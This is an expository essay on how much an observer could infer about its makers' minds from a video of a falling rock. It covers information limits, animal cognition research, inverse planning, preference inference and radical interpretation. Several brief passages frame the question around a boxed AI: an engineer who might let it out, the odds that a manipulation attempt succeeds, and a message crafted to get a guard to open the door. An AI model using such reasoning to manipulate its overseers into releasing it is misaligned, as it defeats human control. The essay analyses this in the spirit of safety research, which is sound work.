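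Gravity limits how big land animals can grow and affects how hard it is to fly. But even with the missing scale of length and time, knowing gravity's strength wouldn't help anyone choose between the psychologies of wolves, honeybees, octopuses and people, because they all evolved under the same gravity.

Air density is harder to get. For a round stone of radius r that falls a short distance h, drag leaves it behind its position in a vacuum by roughly

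$$\Delta y \approx \frac{k h^2}{3}, \qquad k = \frac{3\,C_d\,\rho_{\text{air}}}{8\,\rho_{\text{stone}}\,r}$$

where the two ρ's are densities and C_d, about 0.47 for a smooth ball, describes how the shape resists the air. A stone of ordinary density with a radius of 3 cm ends a one-metre fall about 0.9 mm behind, which is less than one pixel if a pixel covers 1 mm. The formula also contains only the ratio of the two densities, so even a perfect measurement wouldn't give the density of the air by itself. One reader answered the sceptic by recalling that he had measured drag by timing falling coffee filters. That works because coffee filters are light, and a rock is close to the worst object for the purpose. If the observer did find out that the air was dense, it might guess that the makers communicate by sound, which crickets do too.

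The minerals would show what raw materials the makers had, and perhaps something about how their planet formed, but they have no obvious bearing on what the makers want.

Eyes evolve to use the available light, but a species' colour vision can't be inferred from its light source alone. The coffee-filter reader suggested recovering the source's spectrum from lens flare, because a flare can spread light of different wavelengths over different pixels. That might work with a bright lamp in view and a good model of the lens. But honeybees, dogs and most birds live under the same Sun as we do, and none of them has our colour vision. Bees see ultraviolet and not red, dogs have two kinds of colour receptor, and most birds have four.

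Three colour channels are better evidence of three-colour vision, though the tetrachromats in the story show how a file format can mislead. Most digital camera sensors are made of repeating blocks of four cells, one red, one blue and two green, so someone with the raw readings could easily count four colours. An observer who counted correctly would still be far from inferring human psychology, because baboons and macaques have almost the same colour vision as humans.

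The two remaining clues, the camera and the makers' sight, concern the makers themselves. Whoever built the camera can plan, handle materials precisely, and probably build on what others have learned, which rules out baboons. Sight is a reasonable guess too, since pictures are most useful to creatures that can see them, though humans also turn ultrasound echoes and radio waves into pictures. An observer can infer from these clues what the makers can do, but not their loyalties or fears.

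Physical circumstances also don't distinguish one member of the species from another. Two engineers in the same laboratory share all seven items on Marcello's list, but one might let the AI out while the other calls security.

### An upper limit

A result from information theory makes Nick's doubt precise. Let M be the makers' psychology, E their physical circumstances (the planet, the air, the light and so on), and V the video. Suppose that anyone who already knew E would learn nothing more about M by watching V. Then

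$$I(M;V) \le I(M;E)$$

where I is mutual information, measured in bits. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. The proof takes two lines. The information that E and V together provide about M can be split up in either order:

$$I(M;E) + I(M;V \mid E) = I(M;V) + I(M;E \mid V)$$

The second term on the left is the information V adds about M once E is known, which is zero by assumption. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(M;V) can't be larger than I(M;E). The inequality holds whether a planet shapes the minds that evolve on it or those minds later reshape the planet, as long as the video adds nothing once the observer knows the circumstances.

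Suppose a species could have any of 1,024 equally likely psychologies, so an observer needs 10 bits of information to identify the right one. Suppose also that there are four equally common kinds of planet, and each produces a separate set of 256 psychologies. Knowing the kind of planet then provides 2 of the 10 bits. The observer can learn the kind of planet from a perfect video, but 256 psychologies, or 8 bits, would remain, and a hundred more hours of video would not narrow them down.

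A realistic video would be less informative. If it indicated the right kind of planet 70 per cent of the time and each wrong kind 10 per cent of the time, it would provide about 0.64 bits of information, leaving uncertainty equivalent to about 656 equally likely psychologies.

A more intelligent observer can't get past this limit, because thinking about the video adds no data. Intelligence does help an observer reach the limit, because the observer has to work out which minds a given planet would produce. An observer that can't do this may have 2 bits available and extract none. One reader of the 2008 exchange doubted that the correlation was exactly zero, and suggested that an AI with a powerful enough simulation of the makers' physics might form rough early hypotheses about their psychology. That suggestion is compatible with the inequality. The same reader agreed that the AI would have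 to ask questions to find the right hypothesis.

The limit applies to averages, so a single video can tell an observer more than the limit. If one planet in 128 were of a peculiar kind that produced only 8 of the 1,024 psychologies, a video from that planet would provide 7 bits. The possibility of such a video adds less than a tenth of a bit to the average. Anyone deciding whether a video is safe to show should consider these rare videos as well as the average, which is a good reason for Nick's caution about running the test.

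Whether the observer needs to narrow down the 256 remaining psychologies also depends on what it wants to do. If 250 of them would give in to the same plea, the observer doesn't need to know which one it is dealing with. If each calls for a different approach, a single attempt has about a 1 in 256 chance of succeeding. Nick's remark about manipulation strategies in effect assumes that the truth is closer to the second case. He gave no evidence for this, and no one in the exchange offered any against it.

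### Convergence and contingency

The figure of 2 bits in the example was made up. How much a species' circumstances actually reveal about its mind depends on how evolution works. Nick recognized this when he made an exception for strong convergence.

Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits "convergence". Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera-like eyes, although their last common ancestor did not. The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected hundreds of such cases in *Life's Solution* (2003). He concluded that evolution repeatedly produces the same few solutions, and that something like human intelligence was very likely to appear eventually. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum extends this reasoning to other planets. He argues that natural selection should operate wherever there is complex life, and that animals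 everywhere will need to move, find food, and deal with one another.

In *Darwin's aliens* (2017), Levin and colleagues try to predict what aliens are like from theory alone. Complex life on Earth arose in steps, as separate organisms joined together and began to reproduce as a unit, the way cells did when they formed animals. Such unions last only if something keeps the parts from competing with each other. Levin and colleagues therefore expect complex aliens to consist of cooperating parts that are themselves made of cooperating parts. This prediction concerns how aliens' bodies are organised, and a species that fits it could be friendly, murderous or indifferent to strangers.

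These arguments would improve an observer's prior more than they would help it learn from the video. If every technological species had much the same mind whatever its planet was like, the observer could describe the video's makers before watching it, and their circumstances would add almost nothing. If only four of the 1,024 psychologies ever occurred, the observer would begin only 2 bits short of identifying the right one, and no video could provide more than that. The circumstances can be highly informative only if minds differ from planet to planet and the differences follow from conditions the observer can detect.

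The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known case that they don't. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he argued that nobody could have predicted which of the strange animals of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old, would survive. He thought that if we could replay the history of life from that point, chance would change its course each time, and almost none of the replays would produce anything like us. Conway Morris had studied the same fossils and came to nearly the opposite view.

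Since 1988, the microbiologist Richard Lenski has run a small-scale test of whether evolution repeats itself, using twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that began as copies of one ancestor. All twelve converged on faster growth in their flasks, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after some 31,000 generations. When Lenski's group restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again mainly in samples from later generations, so it seems to have depended on earlier mutations that the other populations lacked. The conditions were identical in every flask, so someone who knew only the conditions couldn't have predicted which population would evolve the ability.

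Convergence also seems to be less consistent for minds than for organs. Octopuses have eyes like ours, but most of them live alone and die within a few years, and a large share of their neurons are in their arms. Chimpanzees and bonobos are a closer comparison, living in fairly similar forests on opposite sides of the Congo River. Male chimpanzees dominate females and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. Among bonobos, females often dominate males, and groups that meet may feed together. Some primatologists attribute the difference to bonobos not having to compete with gorillas for food. If they are right, circumstances do explain the difference, but a video of a rock would not reveal the relevant one.

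Yudkowsky's humans are much bolder. They think asexual evolution is the most likely way for aliens this stupid to have ended up with advanced technology. In a comment on *That Alien Message The Animation*, a 2024 adaptation, titotal called this ridiculous. He argued that you can't tell how a creature reproduces by watching it touch a rock, because too many alternatives fit, and that five-dimensional aliens wouldn't even share our periodic table. This is a little unfair to the humans, who also know that the aliens teach slowly and can make stars flicker. But the only technological species the humans can generalise from is their own, which reproduces sexually.

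### What comparative studies measured

Biologists can test the link between circumstances and minds on Earth by asking how well a species' way of life predicts its mental abilities. *The lemur baseline* (2020) sets out biologists' three main ideas about why some primates evolved large brains. Bigger brains may simply help primates learn faster and remember more. They may be for finding food, for example by remembering which trees bear fruit and when. Or they may be for dealing with rivals and allies in a large group, which is known as the social brain hypothesis.

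In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues published a comparison of self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. Their main test used a transparent cylinder, open at both ends, with food in the middle. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (2018) explains that an animal has to go round to an opening instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. Great apes scored highest, and absolute brain size best predicted a species' score. Among primates, species with more varied diets did better, while group size made little difference.

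The study had included only a few birds, and later work on birds soon cast doubt on its result for brain size. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reported that three species of the crow family matched the apes on the cylinder task, although a raven's brain weighs around 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Parrots' poor scores then raised doubts about the test itself. Parrots are among the best animals at giving up a small reward now for a bigger one later, so their scores on the cylinder are hard to interpret. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor?* (2017) raised this problem. The cat study went further and concluded that performance depended on the size of the apparatus rather than the size of the brain.

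If a cat's score depends on the size of a plastic tube, researchers are unsure what they have measured, even though they can handle the animals and repeat the test. An observer with a video of a rock is trying to predict the same sort of trait without meeting the animal.

There is more evidence on brain size, but it is no more settled. The social brain hypothesis owed much to two graphs that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar published in the 1990s. Across primate species, the share of the brain taken up by the neocortex, its outer layer, rose with group size and was unrelated to the amount of fruit in the diet. Alex DeCasien recalls in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that those graphs convinced her as a student, but her own study, *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), found the reverse. It covered more than 140 primate species, over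 three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters after DeCasien and her colleagues allowed for body size and ancestry, and no measure of social life they tried, including group size and mating system, predicted brain size as diet did.

Later work hasn't settled on either answer. *Why big brains?* (2021) reanalysed primates and carnivores. Diet appeared in all of its best models for primates, but two measures of social life were also linked to whole-brain size. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, pooled 44 published analyses and found that the result depended on how brain size was measured. Social life was associated with the absolute size of the brain and the neocortex,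 while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. A 2024 study, *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*, argues that whole-brain size is too crude a measure and that researchers should compare particular brain regions with particular abilities.

Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, now gives both factors a role. He argues that primates grew larger brains as they came to rely on large groups for protection against predators, because they needed those brains to manage their companions. In his account, they could do so only if they ate more fruit, which supplied the energy.

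Suppose the observer learns that a species eats fruit. It can predict that the species has a fairly large brain, whether that brain evolved for remembering trees or for managing allies. But the two explanations suggest very different minds, and the correlation between diet and brain size fits both. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) points out that virtually all the evidence on what drove primate brain evolution is correlational, so better data of the same kind are unlikely to show which explanation is right.

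Even a strong correlation is worth surprisingly few bits. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve) and one explains a share r² of the variation in the other, then

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - r^2)$$

A predictor that explains half of the variation in a trait provides half a bit of information about it, and one that explains three quarters provides one bit. Explaining three quarters of the variation in a mental trait across species would be a very good result in ecology. An observer could add up bits over many separate traits, so the total needn't be tiny. But it would need to know the species' diet, group size, predators and relatives, and it can't learn any of these from the falling rock.

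### The video as something somebody made

The inequality depends on the assumption that the makers' minds affected the video only through their circumstances. This is false of almost any video, because somebody built the camera, pointed it at something, and decided when to start and stop recording. The reader who doubted Nick's zero correlation made the same point by suggesting that the AI consider "what they choose to show you".

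When the video depends on the mind directly, the limit becomes

$$I(M;V) \le I(M;E) + I(M;V \mid E)$$

and the last term is the information in the makers' choices. To continue the example, suppose that half of the 256 remaining psychologies belong to teachers and half to species with no interest in teaching. Teachers send something simple, like a falling rock, nine times out of ten, and the others do so one time in ten. Seeing the rock then provides another 0.53 bits and leaves the equivalent of about 177 psychologies. The observer has made progress, but only because it already knew how alien teachers behave.

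Without that knowledge, the choice of a rock is hard to interpret. The makers might be giving a lesson, testing a camera, or recording an experiment. A security camera might have caught something falling off a shelf. Or the makers might have picked the rock because they thought it would reveal nothing about them, in which case the observer should conclude that they are cautious and possibly afraid of the observer. Each explanation implies a different attitude to the observer, but all of them fit the same frames.

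The framing is a little easier to interpret, and it gives modest evidence about how the makers divide up the world. If the rock is centered in the picture, and the recording starts just before it drops and stops just after it lands, the makers probably treat the rock as one thing and the fall as one event.

The most reliable traces may be in the file format. Many video formats store colour at a quarter of the resolution they use for brightness, because human eyes are poor at seeing fine detail in colour. Most also discard faint, fine patterns that people would hardly notice. Engineers worked out what to discard by studying human vision, so the detail missing from a compressed file roughly shows what its intended viewers can't see. Compression makes a file harder to decode, but an observer that managed it could learn more about human eyes from the missing detail than from the rock. Frame rate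 is a similar clue. Films run at 24 frames a second because that is enough to look like smooth motion to people, while some flies can follow more than 200 flashes a second. The observer would need an independent measure of a second to use this clue.

All of this could add several bits of information, mostly about perception. A cruel species and a kind one with the same eyes would have good reason to adopt the same format.

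### What archaeologists infer from artefacts

Archaeologists often infer minds from the objects people left behind. In a 1953 lecture at Harvard, published in 1954, the British archaeologist Christopher Hawkes ranked what they can infer without written texts. Techniques are the easiest, since the scars on a flint axe show how somebody struck it. How people fed themselves is somewhat harder to infer, their social and political institutions are harder again, and their religion and spiritual life are hardest of all. Archaeologists call this ranking Hawkes's ladder.

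The ranking fits the data processing inequality quite well. A technique marks an object directly, while a belief affects it only through a chain of customs and decisions. Many different beliefs could lead to the same object. For example, the prehistoric temples of Malta contain figures of very fat women. The figures may represent a goddess, but they don't show whether she was one or what anyone believed about her.

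Some of Hawkes's colleagues were even more doubtful. In *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology*, Chapman and Wylie begin with M. A. Smith, a field archaeologist who had worked extensively with Hawkes. In the mid-1950s she read a paper on the limitations of inference to the Prehistoric Society in London. Chapman and Wylie head their discussion with the phrase "an element of conjecture which cannot be tested", which describes the problem with the upper rungs. Anyone can propose that a stone circle served a particular religion, but it is difficult to say what further digging would prove them wrong.

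The most influential reply came in the 1960s from the American archaeologist Lewis Binford. He argued that every part of a society leaves some mark on what it makes and throws away, and that the limits came from archaeologists' methods rather than the remains. For example, if a small child's grave is full of valuable goods, the child can't have earned them, so rank in that society was probably inherited. Archaeologists have since used such evidence to study how inequality arose among hunter-gatherers, a question Hawkes would have placed on the third rung.

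Binford had a point that also applies to the video, since an observer that finds nothing about the makers may not know where to look. But the argument about the child's grave works because we know what children are, that people grieve for them, and that families pass on wealth. Archaeologists also fill gaps by comparing ancient remains with the practices of living peoples, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about how far to trust such comparisons. Even though they belong to the same species as the people they study, they find beliefs the hardest thing to recover. An alien observer would have to make the same inferences without ever having met a person.

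The ranking can reverse when people deliberately record what they think. Because the ancient Egyptians wrote about the afterlife on coffins and tomb walls, scholars can describe in detail what they hoped would happen to them there, but scholars still disagree about how the blocks of the Great Pyramid were raised.

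## From watched behaviour to beliefs and goals

Suppose the camera keeps running after the rock lands, and one of the camera's makers walks into the shot, goes round a puddle and picks up the rock. The observer still can't ask questions or intervene, but what it sees now depends directly on what a member of the species wants and believes. It no longer has to guess at minds from how gravity and air affect a rock. Most human viewers would say at once that the creature wanted the rock and preferred not to get wet.

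Viewers would be adding a good deal to the film, which shows only a shape changing position. Cognitive scientists have a fairly exact account of what people add, and it depends on an assumption that the film can't support.

### Working backwards from a path

Someone who plans starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning runs the other way. The observer assumes that the creature acts roughly rationally, choosing actions that serve its goals at a reasonable cost, given what it believes. For each goal the observer can think of, it works out how likely such a creature would be to act as this one did. Bayes' rule then turns those likelihoods into probabilities for the goals:

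$$P(G \mid a, E) \propto P(a \mid G, E)\,P(G \mid E)$$

Here G is a goal, a is the sequence of actions and E is the environment, including any walls and puddles. The last factor is the observer's prior over goals.

No real creature always takes the best route, so the models allow for slips. At each step, they make an action more probable the better it serves the goal:

$$P(a \mid G, E) \propto e^{\beta V_G(a)}$$

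V is the negative of the total effort the creature can expect to spend before it reaches the goal, and β sets how reliably it picks the option that takes the least effort. If β is 2, an action that takes one unit more effort than another is e², or about 7.4, times less likely. If β is 0.5, it is only about 1.6 times less likely, so the observer should infer much less from each step.

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people reason this way. They told volunteers at MIT that scientists had collected videos of an intelligent alien species. Each alien was a small circle moving across a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three goals marked A, B and C. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. In the first experiment, the video paused partway and 16 people rated how likely each goal was.

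When the wall was solid, an alien that walked round it might equally have been heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap, people who saw the same walk thought B much less likely, because an alien that wanted B would have taken the short cut through the gap. They were comparing the alien's path with others it could have taken.

In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make several trips and predicted its route from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues compared the average answers with three inverse-planning models and with a simple rule based only on the alien's latest step. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

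| Assumption about the alien | Goal now | Goal earlier | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule does nearly as well as the best model in the first column, because on most paths the latest step and the whole history point to the same goal. It fails when the latest steps are ambiguous but earlier ones make the goal clear. No single model does best in all three tasks. People treated the aliens as changing their minds in two of the tasks and as running errands in the third, so even in a maze the observer has to decide what kinds of goals are possible.

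The second experiment also had a slightly different cover story, in which the scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. In the model with changing goals, the value of β that best fitted people's answers fell from 2.0 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have led people to expect more erratic aliens, though the task was also harder. If they are right, what people were told about the aliens' rationality affected how much they learned from the same movements.

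### Adding beliefs

The aliens in the maze could see everything, so observers did not have to infer their beliefs. Eight years later, in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) made the problem harder by hiding part of the world from the character on the screen.

A hungry student leaves his office on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Three trucks sometimes come, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, and that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese least, even though the Mexican truck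 never appeared.

The model that Baker and colleagues built for this infers beliefs and desires together. Write B₀ and B₁ for the student's beliefs before and after he looks, D for his desires, X for what he sees, S for the situation and A for what he does. Then

$$P(B_0,B_1,D,X,S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1,D)\;P(B_1 \mid X,B_0)\;P(X \mid S)\;P(B_0,D,S)$$

The observer starts with a prior over beliefs, desires and situations. The observer then works out what the student could see from where he stood, how a reasonable person would revise his beliefs after seeing it, and what he would then do to get the lunch he wanted. Each step assumes some kind of rationality, in perceiving and believing as well as in acting.

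Sixteen people rated the student's desires and beliefs in 73 short animations. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where every truck was reached 0.72 for desires and −0.02 for beliefs. A version that assumed walking took no effort did almost as badly, because going round the building reveals nothing about the desires or beliefs of a student who doesn't mind walking. A set of simple motion cues nearly matched the full model on beliefs (0.77) but did worst on desires (0.62).

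People can also infer facts about the world from the behaviour of someone who sees more of it than they do. In a second experiment, 176 people online knew which of three food carts a man liked best, but not where the carts were or whether his top two were open. When he glanced at the north spot, went on until he could see the west one, and then returned to the north, people concluded that his favourite cart was in the west but closed, and that his second choice was in the north. The model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the motion cues.

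These fits are impressive, but they measure only agreement with human opinion. Because the circles had no minds, the experiments can show that people reason as if by inverse planning, but not that doing so would lead them to the truth about an alien. The researchers also supplied most of what a real observer would lack. They told people that the circles were agents, marked the possible goals with letters, and drew on the screen what the student could see.

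Baker and colleagues made 78 animations for the first experiment but left five out of the analysis because the paths weren't consistent with a rational agent. That is sensible in a study of how people interpret rational behaviour, but an observer of an unknown species can't leave out behaviour because it looks irrational. Even between humans, the assumption of rationality may go too far. The researchers suggest that people could be right about each other's routes to lunch and still overestimate each other's rationality in other situations.

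### The creature at the fork

A smaller example shows how much depends on the assumption. A creature comes to a fork in a path, with A to the left and B to the right. It goes left every time the observer sees it there.

The obvious explanation is that the creature wants A and acts rationally, which predicts a left turn with probability 0.9, allowing for slips. A left turn is equally likely if the creature wants B and systematically acts against its own goals. The other two combinations, a rational creature that wants B and a self-defeating one that wants A, predict a left turn with probability 0.1.

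Say the observer starts out 80 per cent sure that the creature is rational and has no idea whether it wants A or B. After one left turn, the probability that it wants A rises from 0.5 to 0.74. After two it is 0.793, and after three 0.799. It then stops at 0.8, for good. The early turns rule out the two explanations that predicted right turns, and the likelihood ratio between the two survivors is exactly 1. If r is the prior probability that the creature is rational and g the prior probability that it wants A, then the probability settles at

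$$P(\text{wants A} \mid \text{left, left, left}, \ldots) \;\to\; \frac{g\,r}{g\,r + (1-g)(1-r)}$$

When g is one half, this equals r. However long the observer watches, its confidence that the creature wants A ends up equal to its initial confidence that the creature is rational. An observer with no opinion about rationality (r = 0.5) would learn nothing about the goal from any number of left turns.

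A creature that always acts against its own goals may seem far-fetched, but mistaken beliefs can produce similar behaviour in a more ordinary way. The creature may turn left because it wants B and wrongly thinks that B is there. Watching it helps if it can see what it finds at the end of the path, because a rational creature would learn from its mistake and turn right next time. But this again assumes rationality, now in how the creature updates its beliefs. A creature that never updates them could keep turning left indefinitely, still hoping for B.

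Consistent irrationality can also mislead an observer. The formula with β treats mistakes as random, so they should average out over many observations. But a smoker who tries to quit and relapses every evening is making the same mistake each time. An observer that allowed only for random mistakes would grow more certain with each cigarette that he didn't want to stop.

### Planners and goals in general

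Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem at the fork is completely general. They start from a creature's policy, the full rule for what it does in every situation. They split this into a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation and represents the goals, and a planner p, which turns any set of goals into a policy. The planner contains all of the creature's rationality and all of its biases. A planner and goal pair explains the policy π if

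$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer that knows the environment and a creature's whole policy, π, can predict the creature perfectly and has nothing left to learn by watching. Even so, every possible set of goals is compatible with what the observer knows. For any set of goals R, there is a planner that ignores its goals and always outputs π, and this planner paired with R explains everything the creature does.

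Nobody would take such a planner seriously, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its description length, and then show that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. They describe three:

- The creature has no goals at all. Its planner produces π whatever goals it is given, and R is zero everywhere.
- The creature is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does. R gives 1 to the action that π takes in each situation and 0 to all others, and the planner picks whatever scores highest at that moment.
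- The creature is perfectly self-defeating and hates everything it does. R has the opposite sign, and the planner picks whatever scores lowest.

Anyone who has a correct pair can run the planner on the goals to get π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three. So if K is description length, and c is the length of those few lines,

$$K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(\text{shortest pair}) + c$$

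The same reasoning applies to the pair at the fork. If (p, R) explains the creature's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), in which the creature has the opposite goals and acts against them. Adding or removing the two minus signs takes very little code, so neither version can be much longer than the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove this, assuming a programming language in which the few operations involved are short. They admit that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language, and that you could design one in which the true pair was a single symbol. The other half of their case is a conjecture that a pair people would recognise as a fair account of someone's goals and failings is much longer than the absurd ones.

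Their main argument for this is that human irrationality is untidy. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of these people would have to include the size of that effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational in a standard puzzle after hearing an argument. If judgements about mistakes vary this much for the same behaviour, they must contain information that the behaviour doesn't. Finally, people have long looked for a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour and haven't found one.

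A critic on LessWrong thought that simplicity might still be enough to identify the real planner and goals. Each absurd pair contains the policy, and the shortest way to write down the policy might be as a program that runs the real planner on the real goals. Anyone searching through programs in order of length would then find the real pair first.

This objection is stronger than it looks, because the constant c can make a large difference. If the absurd pairs need 20 more bits than the real pair, Solomonoff's prior makes the real pair about a million times more probable at the start. The inequality guarantees only that the absurd pairs need at most c more bits than the real one. Whether they are simpler than the real pair depends on the conjecture. The objection doesn't help with the reversed pair, though, because a planner that looks for the lowest score takes no more code than one that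 looks for the highest, so code length doesn't favour the creature that wants A.

The critic also asked why the same trick wouldn't make simplicity useless for choosing between theories in every field, since you can negate two parts of any theory and get the same predictions. You can, but in physics this usually does no harm, because a physicist who wants predictions gets the right ones either way. An observer that wants to know what a creature wants, however, has to identify one of the two parts by itself.

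Anyone who plans to help the creature needs it too. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about agents with unreliable reward signals to show how badly help could go. Whatever the helper does, at least one goal compatible with the creature's behaviour would make the helper's loss at least half the maximum.

### More information than the behaviour holds

Armstrong later restated the argument without planners in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. Human preferences and biases together contain more information than human behaviour does, so nobody can infer them from behaviour alone. The missing information has to come from assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as acting sensibly, which he and Mindermann call normative assumptions.

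"They always do exactly what they want" accounts for every detail of behaviour, and it is shorter than any account that specifies which actions were mistakes. A reader objected that talk of beliefs and preferences simplifies the detail of behaviour, which is true of the rough descriptions people give each other.

*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates the argument with someone bidding for chocolate. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to offer what the chocolate is worth to them. The milk chocolate is described as "sweet" and the dark as "sour".

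Suppose the bidder is equally likely to prefer either kind of chocolate, and equally likely to be clear-headed or to bid more for whatever has the nicer label. That makes four equally likely bidders, so identifying this one takes 2 bits of information. Three of the four bid more for the milk chocolate: the clear-headed one who prefers it and the two who follow labels. Seeing which bid is higher therefore provides only about 0.81 bits on average, and watching the auction again adds nothing.

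Swapping the labels would help, but a passive observer can't do that. Armstrong's claim, however, covers the bidder's full policy, including what he would do under labels that nobody has tried. Suppose the observer knew that full policy, and in it the bidder always paid more for chocolate called "sweet". Either the word misleads the bidder about what he will enjoy, or he enjoys chocolate more when it has a pleasant name. The first is a bias and the second is a preference, but he bids the same in both cases.

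### How much this matters to an observer

One reply is that the observer may not need to separate the creature's goals from its planning. At the fork, both remaining explanations predict another left turn with probability 0.9, so an observer that only wants to predict the creature's turn can ignore its goals. Similarly, someone who knew how a guard would respond to every possible message could choose one that persuades the guard to open the door, without any theory of the guard's desires.

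This is a good reply in the theorem's setting, where the observer knows the whole policy, but real observers have seen only a small part of one. A creature that "wants to do whatever it does" could do anything in a situation nobody has filmed, whereas one that wants the rock will presumably go round the next puddle too. People in the third maze experiment predicted new routes by working out where the alien liked to stop. A bounded observer with limited footage will probably need some account of goals to predict much. It can ignore the reversed pair for this purpose, because that pair predicts the same behaviour in every situation.

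The other reply is that the missing assumptions may be modest. An observer at the fork that is 99 per cent sure the creature is rational ends up 99 per cent sure that it wants A, and "creatures tend to go towards what they want" is a modest assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's aims and lapses all the time, and often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, will settle the rest. Other researchers have had some success with particular failings, for example by inferring people's preferences and short-sightedness together.

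In *Preferences and biases*, Armstrong suggests that an AI that understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. In the discussion, someone asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, and the reply was no, though it should get much closer than other approaches. For an observer of another species, a further drawback is that someone must already have written the psychology research, and the obvious candidate is the species the observer is trying to understand. Without that research, the observer has to get its assumptions about minds from somewhere else.

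### Gavagai

Philosophers reached a similar problem much earlier by thinking about language. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also refer to undetached parts of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's history, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but would first have to translate "the same", and a rival translator could keep a different meaning for "gavagai" by translating that phrase differently.

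Quine's linguist tries out "Gavagai?" himself and notes whether people agree, so he has more evidence than someone who only watches. Quine held that even with every such answer, two complete translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and still contradict each other. Physical theories also go beyond the evidence, but Quine thought translation was different because, even once all the physical facts are settled, no further fact makes one manual correct.

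Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, extended the problem to beliefs. People accept a sentence partly because of what it means to them and partly because of what they believe, so a listener who knows only which sentences they accept can't work out the meanings or the beliefs without assuming something about the other. In Davidson's example, a companion watches a ketch sail by and admires the handsome "yawl", which is a different kind of boat. If he has a clear view and good eyesight, you conclude that he uses "yawl" to mean ketch, not that he has made an odd mistake about the position of a mast. Planner and goals are hard to separate for the same reason, because behaviour depends on both.

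Inferring a creature's beliefs from its behaviour involves assuming that it is mostly right about what is in front of it. This is the principle of charity, and Davidson thought it was unavoidable, because we have no grounds for saying that a creature has beliefs unless we can make sense of it as mostly consistent and mostly correct. So he didn't regard the rationality assumption as a guess that might turn out to be false. On his view, saying that a creature wants B and always acts to avoid it doesn't describe a mind. He agreed with Quine that more than one interpretation would remain and that no fact would decide between them, but he compared this to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, where different numbers report the same temperature.

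The principle of charity rules out interpreting a creature as thoroughly self-defeating, but it does much less to settle what the smoker or the chocolate buyer prefers, since both are rational enough to have beliefs on any account.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means by his words if we knew every physical fact about him, down to the particles in his brain. This assumption rules out missing physical facts as the source of any difficulty. Lewis listed constraints that an answer should meet. Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour, and they should be roughly the ones we would have had in his place, with his history and evidence. This form of charity allows Karl to be wrong wherever his evidence was misleading.

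Lewis allowed for some looseness, but he didn't believe that two radically different answers could both meet the constraints perfectly. He said that a proof that they could would only show that we hadn't found all the constraints yet. He presented this as a creed, without proof. If he was right, there are facts about what Karl wants, and an observer who can't find them is missing some of the physical facts. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't contradict him, because it concerns behaviour alone. An observer that could look inside the creature's head might find machinery that resembles one planner more than another, but the observer would still need a way to tell which part of that machinery corresponded to what the creature wants.

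### Treating something as an agent

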